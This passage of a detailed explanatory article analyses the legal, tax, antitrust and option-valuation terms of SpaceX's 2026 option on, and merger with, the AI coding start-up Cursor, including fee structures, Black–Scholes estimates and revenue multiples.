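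To collect the SpaceX shares, each owner also had to complete a form that included a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period. SpaceX left the form out of its public filing, so the length of the lock-up is not known. SpaceX promised to register the shares underlying the replacement options and stock units as soon as practicable after the closing. Once they were registered, employees who received those shares would not have to hold them for six months under Rule 144 before selling them.

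These limits would have caused a serious problem if the owners had owed tax on the exchange immediately. An early investor who had paid $10 for a Cursor share now held SpaceX shares worth about $1,250. The investor could have owed tax on the $1,240 gain without being able to sell shares to pay it, whereas a sale for cash would have provided the money.

SpaceX and Cursor therefore designed the merger to qualify as a "reorganization" under section 368(a) of the US tax code. In a reorganization, shareholders who exchange their shares for the buyer's generally owe no tax until they sell the new ones. They then owe tax on the gain over their original cost, which is $10 in this example. A merger of this form qualifies only if the buyer pays mostly in voting shares, as SpaceX did.

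The companies also agreed that if either side's lawyers could not confirm that the merger qualified, SpaceX would merge Cursor a second time, into a limited liability company that SpaceX owned. It would do so only if the two mergers together would qualify and the second would not seriously harm either company.

Employees with stock units did not benefit from this treatment. US law treats the shares they receive as taxable pay, so the 1.75 million shares for vested units were immediately subject to tax withholding.

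## From the grant of the option to the closing

SpaceX signed the option agreement with Cursor, but under Delaware law a merger also needed approval from Cursor's shareholders. The option would have been worth much less if the shareholders could have vetoed the sale in the summer, so Cursor began collecting approvals in April. The option agreement is not public, so the details come mainly from the merger agreement, in which SpaceX and Cursor recorded the steps they had already taken.

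### Binding Cursor's shareholders

A voting agreement between Cursor and some of its shareholders, dated 7 January 2026, contained a drag-along clause, which lets a specified majority approve a sale and require the other shareholders who signed to go along. Start-ups commonly adopt such clauses so that a small investor cannot hold up a sale.

To use the clause for SpaceX, Cursor needed written consents from:

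- its board of directors
- holders of a majority of the common shares owned by "key holders", a term that normally means founders, who still worked for Cursor
- holders of a majority of the investors' preferred shares, counted as if the investors had converted them into common shares

Investors from Cursor's two seed rounds and its Series A round could have supplied the investors' majority by themselves. They held 53% of the preferred shares in April, if each preferred share converts into one common share. Investors from the later rounds, who had probably paid far more per share, could not have blocked the sale.

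Cursor also asked certain shareholders to sign support and proxy agreements with SpaceX. In such an agreement, a shareholder promises to vote for the merger and gives the buyer a proxy, the right to cast the vote in the shareholder's place. SpaceX could then vote the shares itself if the shareholder changed their mind. The agreements also contained a release of legal claims.

Cursor had its board's consent when it signed the option agreement. It committed only to use "reasonable best efforts" to get the shareholders' signatures, which means making a serious attempt without guaranteeing success.

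| Approval | Timing | Did Cursor obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board's consent to the sale | On or before 19 April | Yes |
| Consents from founders and investors under the drag-along clause | With the April announcement or soon after | Cursor stated only that it had tried |
| Support and proxy agreements | 19 April or soon after | Cursor stated only that it had tried |
| Majority of all shareholder votes for the merger | Within 48 hours of signing on 16 June | Yes, because the merger could not have closed without it |

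SpaceX therefore took the risk in April that the founders and investors would refuse to sign, leaving it with an option on a company whose owners had not agreed to sell. The 48-hour deadline in June limited this risk by letting SpaceX end the merger agreement without paying a fee if Cursor missed it. Cursor also had ten business days to send the remaining shareholders a description of the merger and a form to approve it and give up their right to a court valuation.

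### What Cursor could not do in the meantime

The exclusivity obligations that SpaceX mentioned in its prospectus are the only limits on Cursor known for certain to have applied during the 58 days between the option agreement and the merger agreement. The limits described below come from the merger agreement and applied from 16 June.

Cursor could not seek, encourage or discuss an offer from anyone else for 10% or more of its assets or of any class of its shares. The ban also covered any licence of important Cursor technology, which ruled out a licence-and-hire deal. If another company approached it, Cursor had to tell SpaceX within 48 hours who the bidder was and what it had offered.

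Cursor's board had no right to accept a better offer, a right that the board of a listed company usually keeps until its shareholders have voted. But the merger agreement set no fee for Cursor to pay if it broke the deal, so SpaceX would have had to ask a court to enforce the agreement or sue for damages.

Cursor also had to run its business in the ordinary way. Without SpaceX's written consent, it could not:

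- issue new shares, grant new stock awards or borrow money
- spend more than $5 million on capital investments outside an agreed plan
- buy another business for $5 million or more, or spend $25 million or more on such purchases in total
- hire anyone with base pay above $500,000, or dismiss anyone with base pay above $300,000
- settle a lawsuit for more than $2 million
- sign an important contract for longer than a year, unless it could cancel at short notice without a penalty
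- start a new line of business

These limits were tight for a company of Cursor's size, which took in $5 million in less than a day at its June revenue rate. But SpaceX could not unreasonably refuse consent, and Cursor could go ahead if SpaceX did not refuse within five business days. A confidential schedule listed further exceptions.

Cursor kept making deals. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported that Cursor was buying another company the day before the closing. If the price was $5 million or more, Cursor needed SpaceX's consent unless one of the exceptions applied.

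Similar limits may have applied since April. One passage of the merger agreement refers to actions that would break these rules if Cursor took them between "the date of the Option Agreement" and the closing. This suggests, but does not prove, that the option agreement contained a similar list.

SpaceX accepted few limits on itself. It could not pay dividends, liquidate or change its charter in a way that seriously harmed Cursor's shareholders. It remained free to invest, borrow and buy other companies.

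### Why the conditions ran from April

In the merger agreement, Cursor made dozens of statements about itself, for example about its accounts, lawsuits and ownership of its software. These statements had to be true on 19 April and again at the closing. SpaceX could also refuse to close if, since 19 April, Cursor had suffered a "material adverse effect" (a serious deterioration in its business or finances) and had not recovered.

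The companies chose the April date because they had fixed the price then, so the $60 billion was for Cursor as it stood on 19 April. The baker would want the same protection when buying the shop next door. Without it, if the roof collapsed after she signed the option contract, she would have to choose between paying the full $300,000 for a ruined shop and paying the $50,000 break-up fee. A clause that measures the shop's condition from the day she signed lets her exercise the option and still refuse to complete the purchase unless the owner repairs the roof.

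SpaceX especially needed this protection because it had little time to examine Cursor. The companies signed a confidentiality agreement on 6 April, 13 days before the option agreement. Under the merger agreement, SpaceX also kept its rights even if it had already found a problem during its own inspection.

The June agreement retains some details from April. Its sample price calculation assumes a closing on 10 April, and both companies dated their lists of exceptions to 19 April. It also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Cursor stated that it had suffered no material adverse effect between the date of its latest balance sheet and the date of the option agreement. But the agreement gives the balance sheet date as 30 April, 11 days after the option agreement, so the statement covers no time. The mistake mattered little because SpaceX's right to refuse to close covered the whole period from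 19 April.

Despite this protection, SpaceX had much less freedom to withdraw after exercising the option. Until then, it could decline the purchase for any reason and pay the $10 billion, but afterwards it needed a serious breach by Cursor, a material adverse effect or another of the grounds in the merger agreement.

The companies also defined a material adverse effect narrowly. They excluded missed forecasts and, unless Cursor suffered disproportionately, general declines in the economy or the software industry. They also excluded the deal's effects on Cursor's relations with customers, suppliers and "model partners". Cursor depended on models from SpaceX's competitors. Under the last exclusion, if OpenAI had cut Cursor off in July because of the sale, SpaceX probably could not have cited the loss as a reason to withdraw.

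Courts have rarely let buyers escape on this ground. In Delaware, whose courts hear many disputes over large mergers, no buyer succeeded until 2018, when Fresenius withdrew from its purchase of the drug maker Akorn. SpaceX and Cursor instead chose Texas law and the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024 and had decided few comparable cases.

Cursor had matching protection against a serious deterioration at SpaceX after 19 April. Whatever caused a fall in SpaceX's share price could count as such a deterioration.

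### The exercise and the conditions for closing

SpaceX exercised the option earlier than people close to the deal had expected. On 19 May, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) cited them as saying that SpaceX would proceed 30 days after its shares began trading, which meant July. SpaceX may have notified Cursor slightly before the announcement on 16 June, because the merger agreement, dated the same day, describes the option as exercised "prior to the date hereof".

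SpaceX was now committed to the purchase as well. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) described the agreement as binding and reported that SpaceX had set up a subsidiary called X67 Inc. The subsidiary would merge into Cursor and cease to exist, leaving Cursor as a company owned by SpaceX. Buyers often choose this structure because the acquired company keeps its legal identity and, in most cases, its contracts.

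The merger could close only if:

- no court order or law prohibited it
- the US waiting period for premerger review had ended and antitrust authorities in certain other countries had given any necessary approval
- both companies had kept their promises in all material respects, and their statements about themselves were still sufficiently accurate
- neither company had suffered a continuing material adverse effect since 19 April
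- Cursor's shareholders had approved the merger
- the stock exchange had authorised the new SpaceX shares for listing

SpaceX's shareholders did not have to vote, and SpaceX did not need to raise money because it was paying in shares. Apart from the antitrust reviews, most of the conditions were therefore within the companies' control.

Both companies had to use reasonable best efforts to win antitrust approval. They had 20 business days, until about 15 July, to file for premerger review in the United States. SpaceX paid the filing fees and led the strategy, but it had to consult Cursor. Each company needed the other's consent to agree with an authority to delay the closing, or to withdraw and resubmit the US filing to restart the waiting period.

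The SpaceX–Cursor agreement was less clear about how much SpaceX would have had to give up to win approval. Some merger agreements require the buyer to accept any demand from regulators, even to sell part of its business, while others limit what the buyer must sell. This one did neither, so the outcome of a dispute would have depended on what a court considered reasonable.

### Deadlines and ways out

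The companies had 270 days, until 13 March 2027, to close the deal. If only antitrust approval was still missing by then, either company could extend the deadline by 90 days, to 11 June. Only SpaceX could extend it by another 90 days, to 9 September 2027. The limits on Cursor's business could therefore have lasted for almost 15 months after signing.

Either company could end the agreement if a final court order or law prohibited the merger, or if the other company committed a serious breach and did not fix it within 30 days of being notified. Either could also end it after the deadline, unless its own breach had caused the delay. If SpaceX refused to close after all its conditions were met, Cursor could end the agreement after giving three business days' notice.

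SpaceX could also end the merger agreement if it ended the compute agreement because of a "specified material breach", presumably by Cursor. The companies defined that term in the compute agreement, which is not public.

What SpaceX owed Cursor depended on why the merger failed:

| Reason the merger agreement ends | Fee to Cursor |
|---|---|
| Only antitrust approval is missing at the deadline, or a final antitrust ruling blocks the merger | $4 billion |
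| Cursor ends the agreement because SpaceX commits a serious breach or refuses to close | $10 billion |
| SpaceX ends the agreement because of a serious breach by Cursor | None |
| SpaceX ends the agreement because Cursor's shareholders do not approve in time | None |
| SpaceX ends both agreements over a specified material breach of the compute agreement | None |
| Both companies agree to end the agreement | None, unless they agree on a payment |

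SpaceX would not have owed the $10 billion fee if a specified material breach had entitled it to end the compute agreement, even if it had not yet done so.

The companies split both fees as they had split the April fees, into a 15% termination fee and an 85% deferred payment for services. The $4 billion would therefore have consisted of a $600 million termination fee and $3.4 billion for services. As a listed company, SpaceX would have had to pay in cash within 15 business days.

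ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* (2026) mentioned only a $10 billion break-up fee, but SpaceX would have owed $4 billion if regulators had blocked the purchase. The $4 billion fee is the better comparison with what AT&T and Adobe paid after regulators obstructed their takeovers. It was 6.7% of the price, between Adobe's 5.0% and the 7.7% that AT&T paid in cash.

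If SpaceX had regretted the purchase, it might have been tempted to let the review fail and save the $6 billion difference. But if SpaceX had neglected its duty to seek approval, Cursor could have ended the agreement for breach and claimed the full $10 billion.

SpaceX also could no longer avoid the purchase by paying $10 billion. Under the merger agreement, Cursor could ask a court to order SpaceX to complete it. Cursor could seek the order and the fee at the same time but receive only one. So if Cursor's value had collapsed after June for a reason that did not count as a material adverse effect, SpaceX might still have had to issue $60 billion in shares to buy the company.

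### How US premerger rules treat an option

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires premerger review before large acquisitions. The buyer and the company it wants to buy send information about the deal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They then normally wait 30 days before closing while the agencies examine the deal. If the agencies want to investigate further, they issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must supply these and then usually wait another 30 days. A second request often adds many months.

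Granting an option does not normally require a filing, because the holder does not yet own shares or have votes. Exercising the option does require one if the deal is large enough, and the buyer must wait for the review to end before receiving the shares. SpaceX's option was a right to carry out a merger, but the same reasoning applies because Cursor's owners kept their shares in April.

The agencies can still object if an option already gives its holder the main benefits and risks of ownership, such as votes, dividends and changes in value. In April, SpaceX had only some of these. It would gain if Cursor became worth more than $60 billion, and it may have received proxies from some shareholders, though a proxy that covers only the vote on a sale gives a buyer no control over daily business. SpaceX received no dividends, and it could leave Cursor's owners with most of the loss if the company's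 value fell.

SpaceX could in principle have requested the antitrust review before exercising the option, but the companies would have had to swear that they intended in good faith to complete the deal. That would have been difficult for SpaceX, which was still telling investors on 1 June that it could not predict whether it would buy Cursor. The option thus let SpaceX secure the price in April and leave the review until the summer.

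### Joint work before clearance

Two US laws limited how closely SpaceX and Cursor could work together before the closing. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act forbids a buyer to take control of the other company's business before the waiting period ends. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping", and the penalty can exceed $50,000 a day. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, and it still applies to merging competitors until the merger closes.

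In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for gun-jumping. According to the FTC, the buyers had halted the seller's new drilling and become involved in its customer dealings before the waiting period ended. Limits on unusual spending, like those Cursor accepted, are normal in a merger agreement. The risk of a violation is greater if the buyer starts making the other company's routine decisions.

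Independent companies may also buy from each other and develop products together. The compute agreement helped SpaceX and Cursor here because it was a separate contract with its own commercial purpose, and they could have carried it out even if SpaceX had never bought Cursor. In July, while the merger was still pending, they released a joint model, Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web.

The compute agreement would not have justified every kind of cooperation. SpaceX could not have set Cursor's prices, for example. Cursor also had to be careful with confidential information about its purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, because SpaceX competed with both. How the companies handled such information is not public.

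### The review and the closing

US law keeps premerger filings confidential, and the agencies normally announce a clearance only if they end the waiting period early. The dates of SpaceX's filing and clearance are not known, but they can be roughly estimated from the merger agreement.

The companies had to close within four business days of meeting the last condition, unless they agreed on another date. They closed on Friday, 14 August, so they probably met that condition between 10 and 14 August. If that condition was the end of an ordinary 30-day waiting period, they filed in the second week of July, just before their deadline. They could also have filed earlier and then waited for approval from another country. SpaceX kept the list of countries whose approval it needed out of its public filing.

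The US agencies very probably did not conduct a long investigation, because the purchase closed only 59 days after the companies signed the merger agreement. They may still have asked informal questions during the waiting period.

The timing was favourable for SpaceX. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), a law firm's review, described the United States as more permissive towards technology mergers in the first half of the year. A federal court had also struck down rules that required much more information in premerger filings. SpaceX had no coding product comparable to Cursor's, so the merger removed little direct competition. Regulators could have worried more about whether Cursor would keep offering competitors' models on fair terms. The agencies can still challenge a merger on such grounds after the waiting period ends, even once the deal has closed.

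*SpaceX wrapping $60bn Cursor acquisition* (Forrester, 2026) reported that by 12 August Cursor had told its staff at a company-wide meeting that the purchase could close very soon. Cursor announced the completion in a blog post on the day of the closing, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026). Under the merger agreement, Cursor's directors resigned and X67's directors took their places. The closing came 211 days before the first deadline, and SpaceX owed Cursor neither the $4 billion nor the $10 billion fee.

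## What the option was worth and when it paid to use it

Under the April agreements, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or decline and owe $10 billion, so buying could make sense even if Cursor was worth less than $60 billion.

### The exercise rule

Let V be Cursor's value to SpaceX in billions of dollars. V includes everything SpaceX expected to gain from owning Cursor, such as improvements to SpaceX's own models, so it can differ from what another investor would pay.

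If SpaceX buys, it receives V and gives up 60, for a result of V − 60. If it declines, its result is −10. Buying is therefore better when V is greater than 50.

| Cursor's value to SpaceX (V) | Result of buying | Result of declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | −$30 billion | −$10 billion | Decline |
| $45 billion | −$15 billion | −$10 billion | Decline |
| $50 billion | −$10 billion | −$10 billion | No difference |
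| $55 billion | −$5 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $60 billion | 0 | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $80 billion | +$20 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |

If Cursor were worth $55 billion to SpaceX, it would be rational for SpaceX to buy it for $60 billion, because overpaying by $5 billion is better than paying $10 billion to decline. Similarly, the baker should buy the $300,000 shop if it is worth more than $250,000 to her, since leaving costs her $50,000.

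The rule applies only to the decision in June. In April, SpaceX could also have signed nothing and paid nothing. If Cursor was worth $55 billion, buying it in June was the right decision, but SpaceX still lost $5 billion overall. SpaceX's decision to exercise the option therefore suggests that it valued Cursor at more than about $50 billion, but not necessarily that it thought $60 billion was a fair price.

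SpaceX would have kept any improvements to Grok from the joint work even if it had declined to buy Cursor, which slightly raises the threshold for buying. If these improvements were worth $3 billion, declining would have cost a net $7 billion, and Cursor would have had to be worth more than $53 billion, rather than $50 billion, to justify the purchase.

The antitrust review had the opposite effect, because a blocked merger would have cost SpaceX $4 billion instead of $10 billion. A 10% chance of a block would lower the threshold from $50 billion to about $49.3 billion.

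### The same results as a $50 billion option

SpaceX's results match those of a more familiar contract, in which a buyer pays $10 billion for an option and can then acquire Cursor for another $50 billion. If the buyer uses that option, it has spent $60 billion in total. If not, it has lost $10 billion. In symbols, with "max" meaning the larger of two numbers:

max(V − 60, −10) = max(V − 50, 0) − 10

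This is why the former trader Hypercall quoted saw a $50 billion option in the deal, and why Tunguz (2026) is titled *A $10 Billion Call Option*. The two contracts differ in when and how the buyer pays.

The buyer of an ordinary option pays for it at the start, but SpaceX paid nothing in April and would have owed the $10 billion only after ending the agreement. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a payment of $10 billion due in 0.7 years is worth about $9.7 billion today, so the delay saved SpaceX roughly $300 million. SpaceX also didn't have to come up with $10 billion before its stock market listing.

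The form of payment matters much more. After the listing, SpaceX would pay the fees in cash but pay for Cursor in shares, which can be worth more or less than their market price. The value Cursor needed to reach therefore depends on what the 464.5 million shares and awards SpaceX gave were really worth:

| What a SpaceX share was really worth | Real cost of buying Cursor | Buying beats declining if Cursor is worth more than |
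|---|---|---|
| $62 (Morningstar's estimate) | $29 billion | $19 billion |
| $129 (average price before closing) | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| $169 (Morningstar's best case) | $78 billion | $68 billion |
| $211 (approximate price on 16 June) | $98 billion | $88 billion |

Anyone who agreed with Morningstar that the shares were overvalued should have favoured the purchase even at a low estimate of Cursor's value, while someone who thought the June price was right should have required a much higher estimate. SpaceX could not have done this calculation exactly in June, because the number of shares depended on the price in August.

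After SpaceX's shares surged, some commentators argued that the purchase cost almost nothing. 24/7 Wall St's *SpaceX’s Market Cap Surge* (2026) described the $60 billion as close to "a rounding error", after the podcast host John Coogan pointed out that SpaceX's market value had risen by more than four times Cursor's price. Fortune called the shares a "supercurrency" for acquisitions.

The surge in SpaceX's share price made Cursor easier to afford but no more valuable, and SpaceX still had to hand over shares with a market value of $60 billion at closing. The argument that the surge made Cursor "nearly free" works only if the shares were overvalued and stayed overvalued until the closing, and they lost much of their gain before SpaceX issued any to Cursor's owners. Shortly before the closing, OnlyCFO wrote that SpaceX probably felt it was paying about $125 billion. That figure is equally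 doubtful because it values the shares at their June peak.

### Pricing the option

The Black–Scholes formula, which the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, is the standard way to estimate the value of an option. Without interest, it is:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the value of the option.
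- S is the current value of the thing the holder may buy. Cursor was negotiating a funding round at about $50 billion in April, so S is 50.
- K is the price the holder pays to use the option, also 50 here.
- T is the time left in years. From 19 April to the end of 2026 is about 0.7 years.
- σ (sigma) is the yearly volatility, a measure of how widely the value swings.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
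- N(d) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below d.

At a volatility of 60%, σ√T is 0.6 × 0.837, or about 0.502. Because S and K are equal, ln(S/K) is zero, so d₁ is 0.251 and d₂ is −0.251. Their cumulative normal probabilities are 0.599 and 0.401, so the option is worth 50 × 0.599 − 50 × 0.401, or about $9.9 billion.

That is almost exactly the $10 billion SpaceX stood to pay. The option is worth $6.6 billion at a volatility of 40% and about $13 billion at 80%. Higher volatility makes an option more valuable because the holder benefits from large gains but can decline to buy after large losses.

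Hypercall's *SpaceX Paid $10 Billion for a Call Option on Cursor* worked backwards from the $10 billion payment to the volatility that would justify it, about 58%, slightly lower than the result without interest. Hypercall compared this with the volatility traders were using in April to price options of similar length, which was 42% for the chip maker Nvidia, 44.5% for Bitcoin and 101% for Bloom Energy, a listed fuel-cell maker. It concluded that SpaceX had got a good deal, since a fast-growing private start-up is probably riskier than Nvidia.

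Hypercall has an interest in this conclusion because it is building a market for options on private companies and presented the Cursor deal as proof of demand for them. The comparison is reasonable but depends on the deadline, which Hypercall assumed was in late 2026. Under the terms SpaceX later published, the option could last until 30 October at most, and the June listing brought the deadline forward to about 25 July.

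| Yearly volatility | Option to 31 December | Option to 30 October | Option to 25 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6.6 billion | $5.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 60% | $9.9 billion | $8.7 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 80% | $13.1 billion | $11.5 billion | $8.2 billion |

On the assumptions used so far, the option ending in July would be worth $10 billion only if volatility were about 98%, close to Bloom Energy's, so SpaceX agreed to pay too much for the right to wait. But it may have thought from the start that Cursor was worth more than $50 billion. If it valued Cursor at $60 billion, even the July option was worth about $12.9 billion at 60% volatility.

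### What the formula leaves out

Cursor's starting value is the least reliable number in the calculation. Cursor's shares did not trade on any market, and the $50 billion figure came from talks about a funding round that had not closed. At 60% volatility and 0.7 years, the option is worth $4.8 billion if Cursor started at $40 billion and $16.6 billion if it started at $60 billion. A $10 billion error in the starting value changes the option's value about as much as switching from Nvidia's volatility to 80%.

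The lack of a market also makes the formula less reliable. Black and Scholes showed that a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by continually buying and selling the underlying asset, which ties the option's price to the asset's. Nobody could do this with Cursor's shares. The formula also assumes that values move smoothly, but a start-up's value can rise or fall by billions overnight when it releases a successful model or loses a supplier. Its results are therefore rough guides rather than prices at which anyone would have traded.

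The deal also changed what Cursor was worth, because SpaceX was supplying it with chips that could improve its models. An investor with an option on Nvidia shares, by contrast, has no effect on Nvidia. Hypercall described a feedback loop in which better models raise Cursor's value, which makes SpaceX more likely to buy.

The effect could also be negative. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Granda (2026) considered Cursor's support for models from many companies its strongest protection against competitors, and warned that SpaceX might drive some users away by pushing them towards Grok.

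Hypercall counted the chips as a second payment for the option. It estimated their rental value at $5 billion to $10 billion, which raised the volatility needed to justify the cost to about 91%. The rental estimate is probably much too high. Hypercall started from SpaceX's claim that its Colossus data centre had the computing power of a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but SpaceX never said Cursor would get all of it.

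Shortly before the deal, Cursor was renting tens of thousands of chips from xAI. Renting 50,000 H100s for eight months would cost about $600 million at the rates Hypercall used, $2.00 to $2.30 an hour per chip. Cursor also gave staff time and data to SpaceX in return.

SpaceX used the option on 16 June, with about 39 days left, which was earlier than would be optimal under the formula. A holder normally gains by waiting, because it could still learn that buying is a mistake. If SpaceX valued Cursor at exactly $50 billion, the right to wait was worth about $3.9 billion at 60% volatility. At $80 billion, it was worth less than $0.1 billion, because Cursor was very unlikely to lose $30 billion of value in 39 days.

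SpaceX exercised the option immediately, which suggests that it valued Cursor at well above $50 billion. It may also have wanted to avoid delay, because the companies could not fully combine their work until the merger closed.

### Was Cursor worth $60 billion?

Investors often compare the price of a fast-growing company with its yearly revenue rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Granda calculated that SpaceX would pay 30 times Cursor's $2 billion rate, compared with 25 times at the funding round's $50 billion valuation. He called the price "rich but not irrational" and saw the extra $10 billion as a premium for risk.

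Estimates of Cursor's revenue varied widely. Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* put the revenue rate at $100 million at the end of 2024 and about $4 billion by May 2026, but IDC's figure for June was about $2.6 billion.

| Date | Estimated yearly revenue rate | Source | $60 billion as a multiple | $50 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $2 billion | Granda | 30 | 25 |
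| May 2026 | $4 billion | Sacra | 15 | 12.5 |
| June 2026 | $2.6 billion | IDC | 23 | 19 |

Cursor's revenue is unlikely to have fallen by a third in a month, so at least one of the last two estimates is probably wrong. IDC's estimate is safer to use because it fits better with the other published figures. In early June, *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) put the $60 billion price at 20 to 30 times Cursor's revenue, which implies annualized revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion.

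The last column is the relevant one for the June decision because SpaceX would have to pay $10 billion if it declined. On IDC's figure, it therefore had to justify paying 19 times revenue rather than 23.

These multiples leave out costs. Cursor's profits are not public, as Tully noted, and the company paid others for many of the models it offered. If half its revenue went to those suppliers, SpaceX paid about 46 times what was left before salaries and other expenses.

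Cursor's revenue was nonetheless large compared with that of SpaceX's own AI business. 24/7 Wall St's *Elon Musk Just Revealed the Future of SpaceX* (2026) reported that the AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. Cursor's June revenue rate works out to about $650 million a quarter.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley was much more optimistic than PitchBook. Its analysts expected Cursor to bring in $2.5 billion in revenue for SpaceX in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027, according to Mullick (2026) in *SpaceX’s $60 billion cursor bet could fuel AI growth*. The 2027 figure is five times IDC's June rate. At that level, SpaceX would have paid less than five times Cursor's revenue for the year.

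Morgan Stanley forecast $33 billion in annual recurring revenue (income from continuing subscriptions) for 2030. Forrester quoted the bank's analyst Adam Jonas as arguing that code generation would become a commodity and that profits would go to companies that, like Cursor, control the data and the place where customers use the code. The forecast excluded possible new products, such as those priced by completed work instead of by user.

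Whether SpaceX should have bought Cursor depends heavily on this forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that investors in 2030 value Cursor at five times its revenue, or $165 billion, and that SpaceX requires a return of 20% a year for waiting four years. Cursor would then be worth about $80 billion today, and buying would clearly be the better choice. If revenue reaches only half the forecast, the value falls to $40 billion, and SpaceX should have declined. On these assumptions, SpaceX needed Cursor to reach about $21 billion in yearly revenue by 2030, eight times its rate in June.

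Morgan Stanley also described a "bull case", its most favourable scenario, in which a SpaceX share would be worth $600. Jonas said Cursor could be a major reason for a rise of that size. But this scenario would add about $6 trillion to SpaceX's value, 100 times what SpaceX paid for Cursor, so it does little to show whether $60 billion was a fair price.

None of these sources is entirely disinterested:

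- Morgan Stanley, like other large investment banks, earns fees from arranging share sales and takeovers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with companies such as SpaceX.
- Tunguz is a venture investor, and venture investors benefit when start-ups sell for high prices.
- PitchBook sells data and research to investors and has less to gain from a high valuation. It belongs to Morningstar, so the two firms' doubts about SpaceX's share price are not fully independent.

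SpaceX's results since the closing do not settle the question. Revenue in its AI business rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but that business includes Grok, X and the computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google, as well as Cursor.

SpaceX owned Cursor for only the last 48 days of the quarter. At an annual revenue rate of $2.6 billion to $4 billion, Cursor would have brought in roughly $340 million to $530 million in that time, at most about a tenth of the increase. Most of the growth must have come from elsewhere, and Anthropic's contract alone was worth $1.25 billion a month.

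### Was the choice real?

Commentators disagreed about whether SpaceX was still deciding between April and June or had in effect already bought Cursor.

Granda thought SpaceX had a real choice. He expected it to buy Cursor if Cursor used Colossus to train a coding model that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. If the training failed, he expected SpaceX to pay the $10 billion and avoid spending another $50 billion on technology that had not helped it.

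Tully thought the purchase "highly likely" because cancelling would cost $10 billion. In April, bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that SpaceX would acquire Cursor in 2026 at 78%, while Hypercall's pricing model gave 43%.

Hypercall gave several reasons for the gap. Option formulas use risk-adjusted probabilities, which are usually lower than the real chance of a good outcome. SpaceX might also value Cursor more than other investors would, and the chips SpaceX supplied could raise Cursor's value further.

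The fee alone does not explain why the purchase was so likely. With a starting value of $50 billion, 60% volatility and 0.7 years, the formula gives a 27% chance that Cursor would end up worth more than $60 billion and a 40% chance that it would be worth more than $50 billion. The fee therefore raised the chance of a purchase by 13 percentage points, to a level still below half. With the same volatility and time, a 78% chance would require Cursor to have been worth about $84 billion to SpaceX in April. Those who considered the purchase nearly certain must have believed that SpaceX wanted Cursor much more than other investors did, or that Musk had already decided to buy it.

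After its listing, SpaceX could also afford to decline the purchase. If Cursor had been worth $30 billion to SpaceX, paying $10 billion to decline would have left it $20 billion better off than buying Cursor for $60 billion.

The events of May and June support the view that SpaceX had largely decided to buy Cursor. By 19 May, Bloomberg's sources were saying that it planned to do so. SpaceX had not finished examining Cursor on 1 June, yet it exercised the option 15 days later, before the agreed period had begun. On the day of the closing, Cursor wrote that the merger completed "the acquisition process that started in April", but this is weaker evidence than Bloomberg's report because the outcome was already known.

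Granda's test is harder to apply. SpaceX and Cursor released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, about a month after SpaceX exercised the option. SpaceX may have seen promising results during training, but it did not wait to see how customers received the model.

SpaceX probably intended early on to buy Cursor, and certainly planned to by mid-May. The option still protected it against serious setbacks, such as a hidden problem at Cursor or a sharp fall in the value of AI companies. It also let SpaceX postpone the purchase until its own shares had a market price. Granda thought the uncertain timing would also let SpaceX leave details about Cursor out of its prospectus, though SpaceX did disclose the main terms of the deal there.

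## What Cursor gained and gave up

Cursor was about to raise money from investors when it signed with SpaceX on 19 April. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) had reported advanced talks over a funding round of about $2 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which already owned part of Cursor, was going to be one of the lead investors. The chip maker Nvidia planned to take part, and another venture firm, Thrive Capital, was in talks to join.

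### The funding round Cursor passed up

The valuation of more than $50 billion excluded the $2 billion of new money. At exactly $50 billion, the investors would have received 2/52 of the company, or 3.8%. Cursor's existing owners would have kept the other 96.2%, and Cursor would have stayed independent.

Cursor's valuation had already risen very quickly:

| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
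| Start of 2025 | Funding round co-led by Andreessen Horowitz | $2.5 billion |
| June 2025 | $900 million funding round | $9.9 billion |
| November 2025 | $2.3 billion funding round | $29.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $2 billion funding round under negotiation | More than $50 billion, before the new money |
| April 2026 | SpaceX's option | $60 billion |

The $60 billion option price was 24 times Cursor's valuation at the start of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz first led a funding round when Cursor was valued at $400 million. By April 2026 the firm was Cursor's largest outside shareholder, with a stake of roughly 10% that would be worth about $6 billion at SpaceX's price, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX’s Cursor Bid* (2026).

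SpaceX's price was about 20% above the valuation in the funding round, but SpaceX paid nothing at signing and could still decide not to buy. The round would have given Cursor $2 billion in cash within days.

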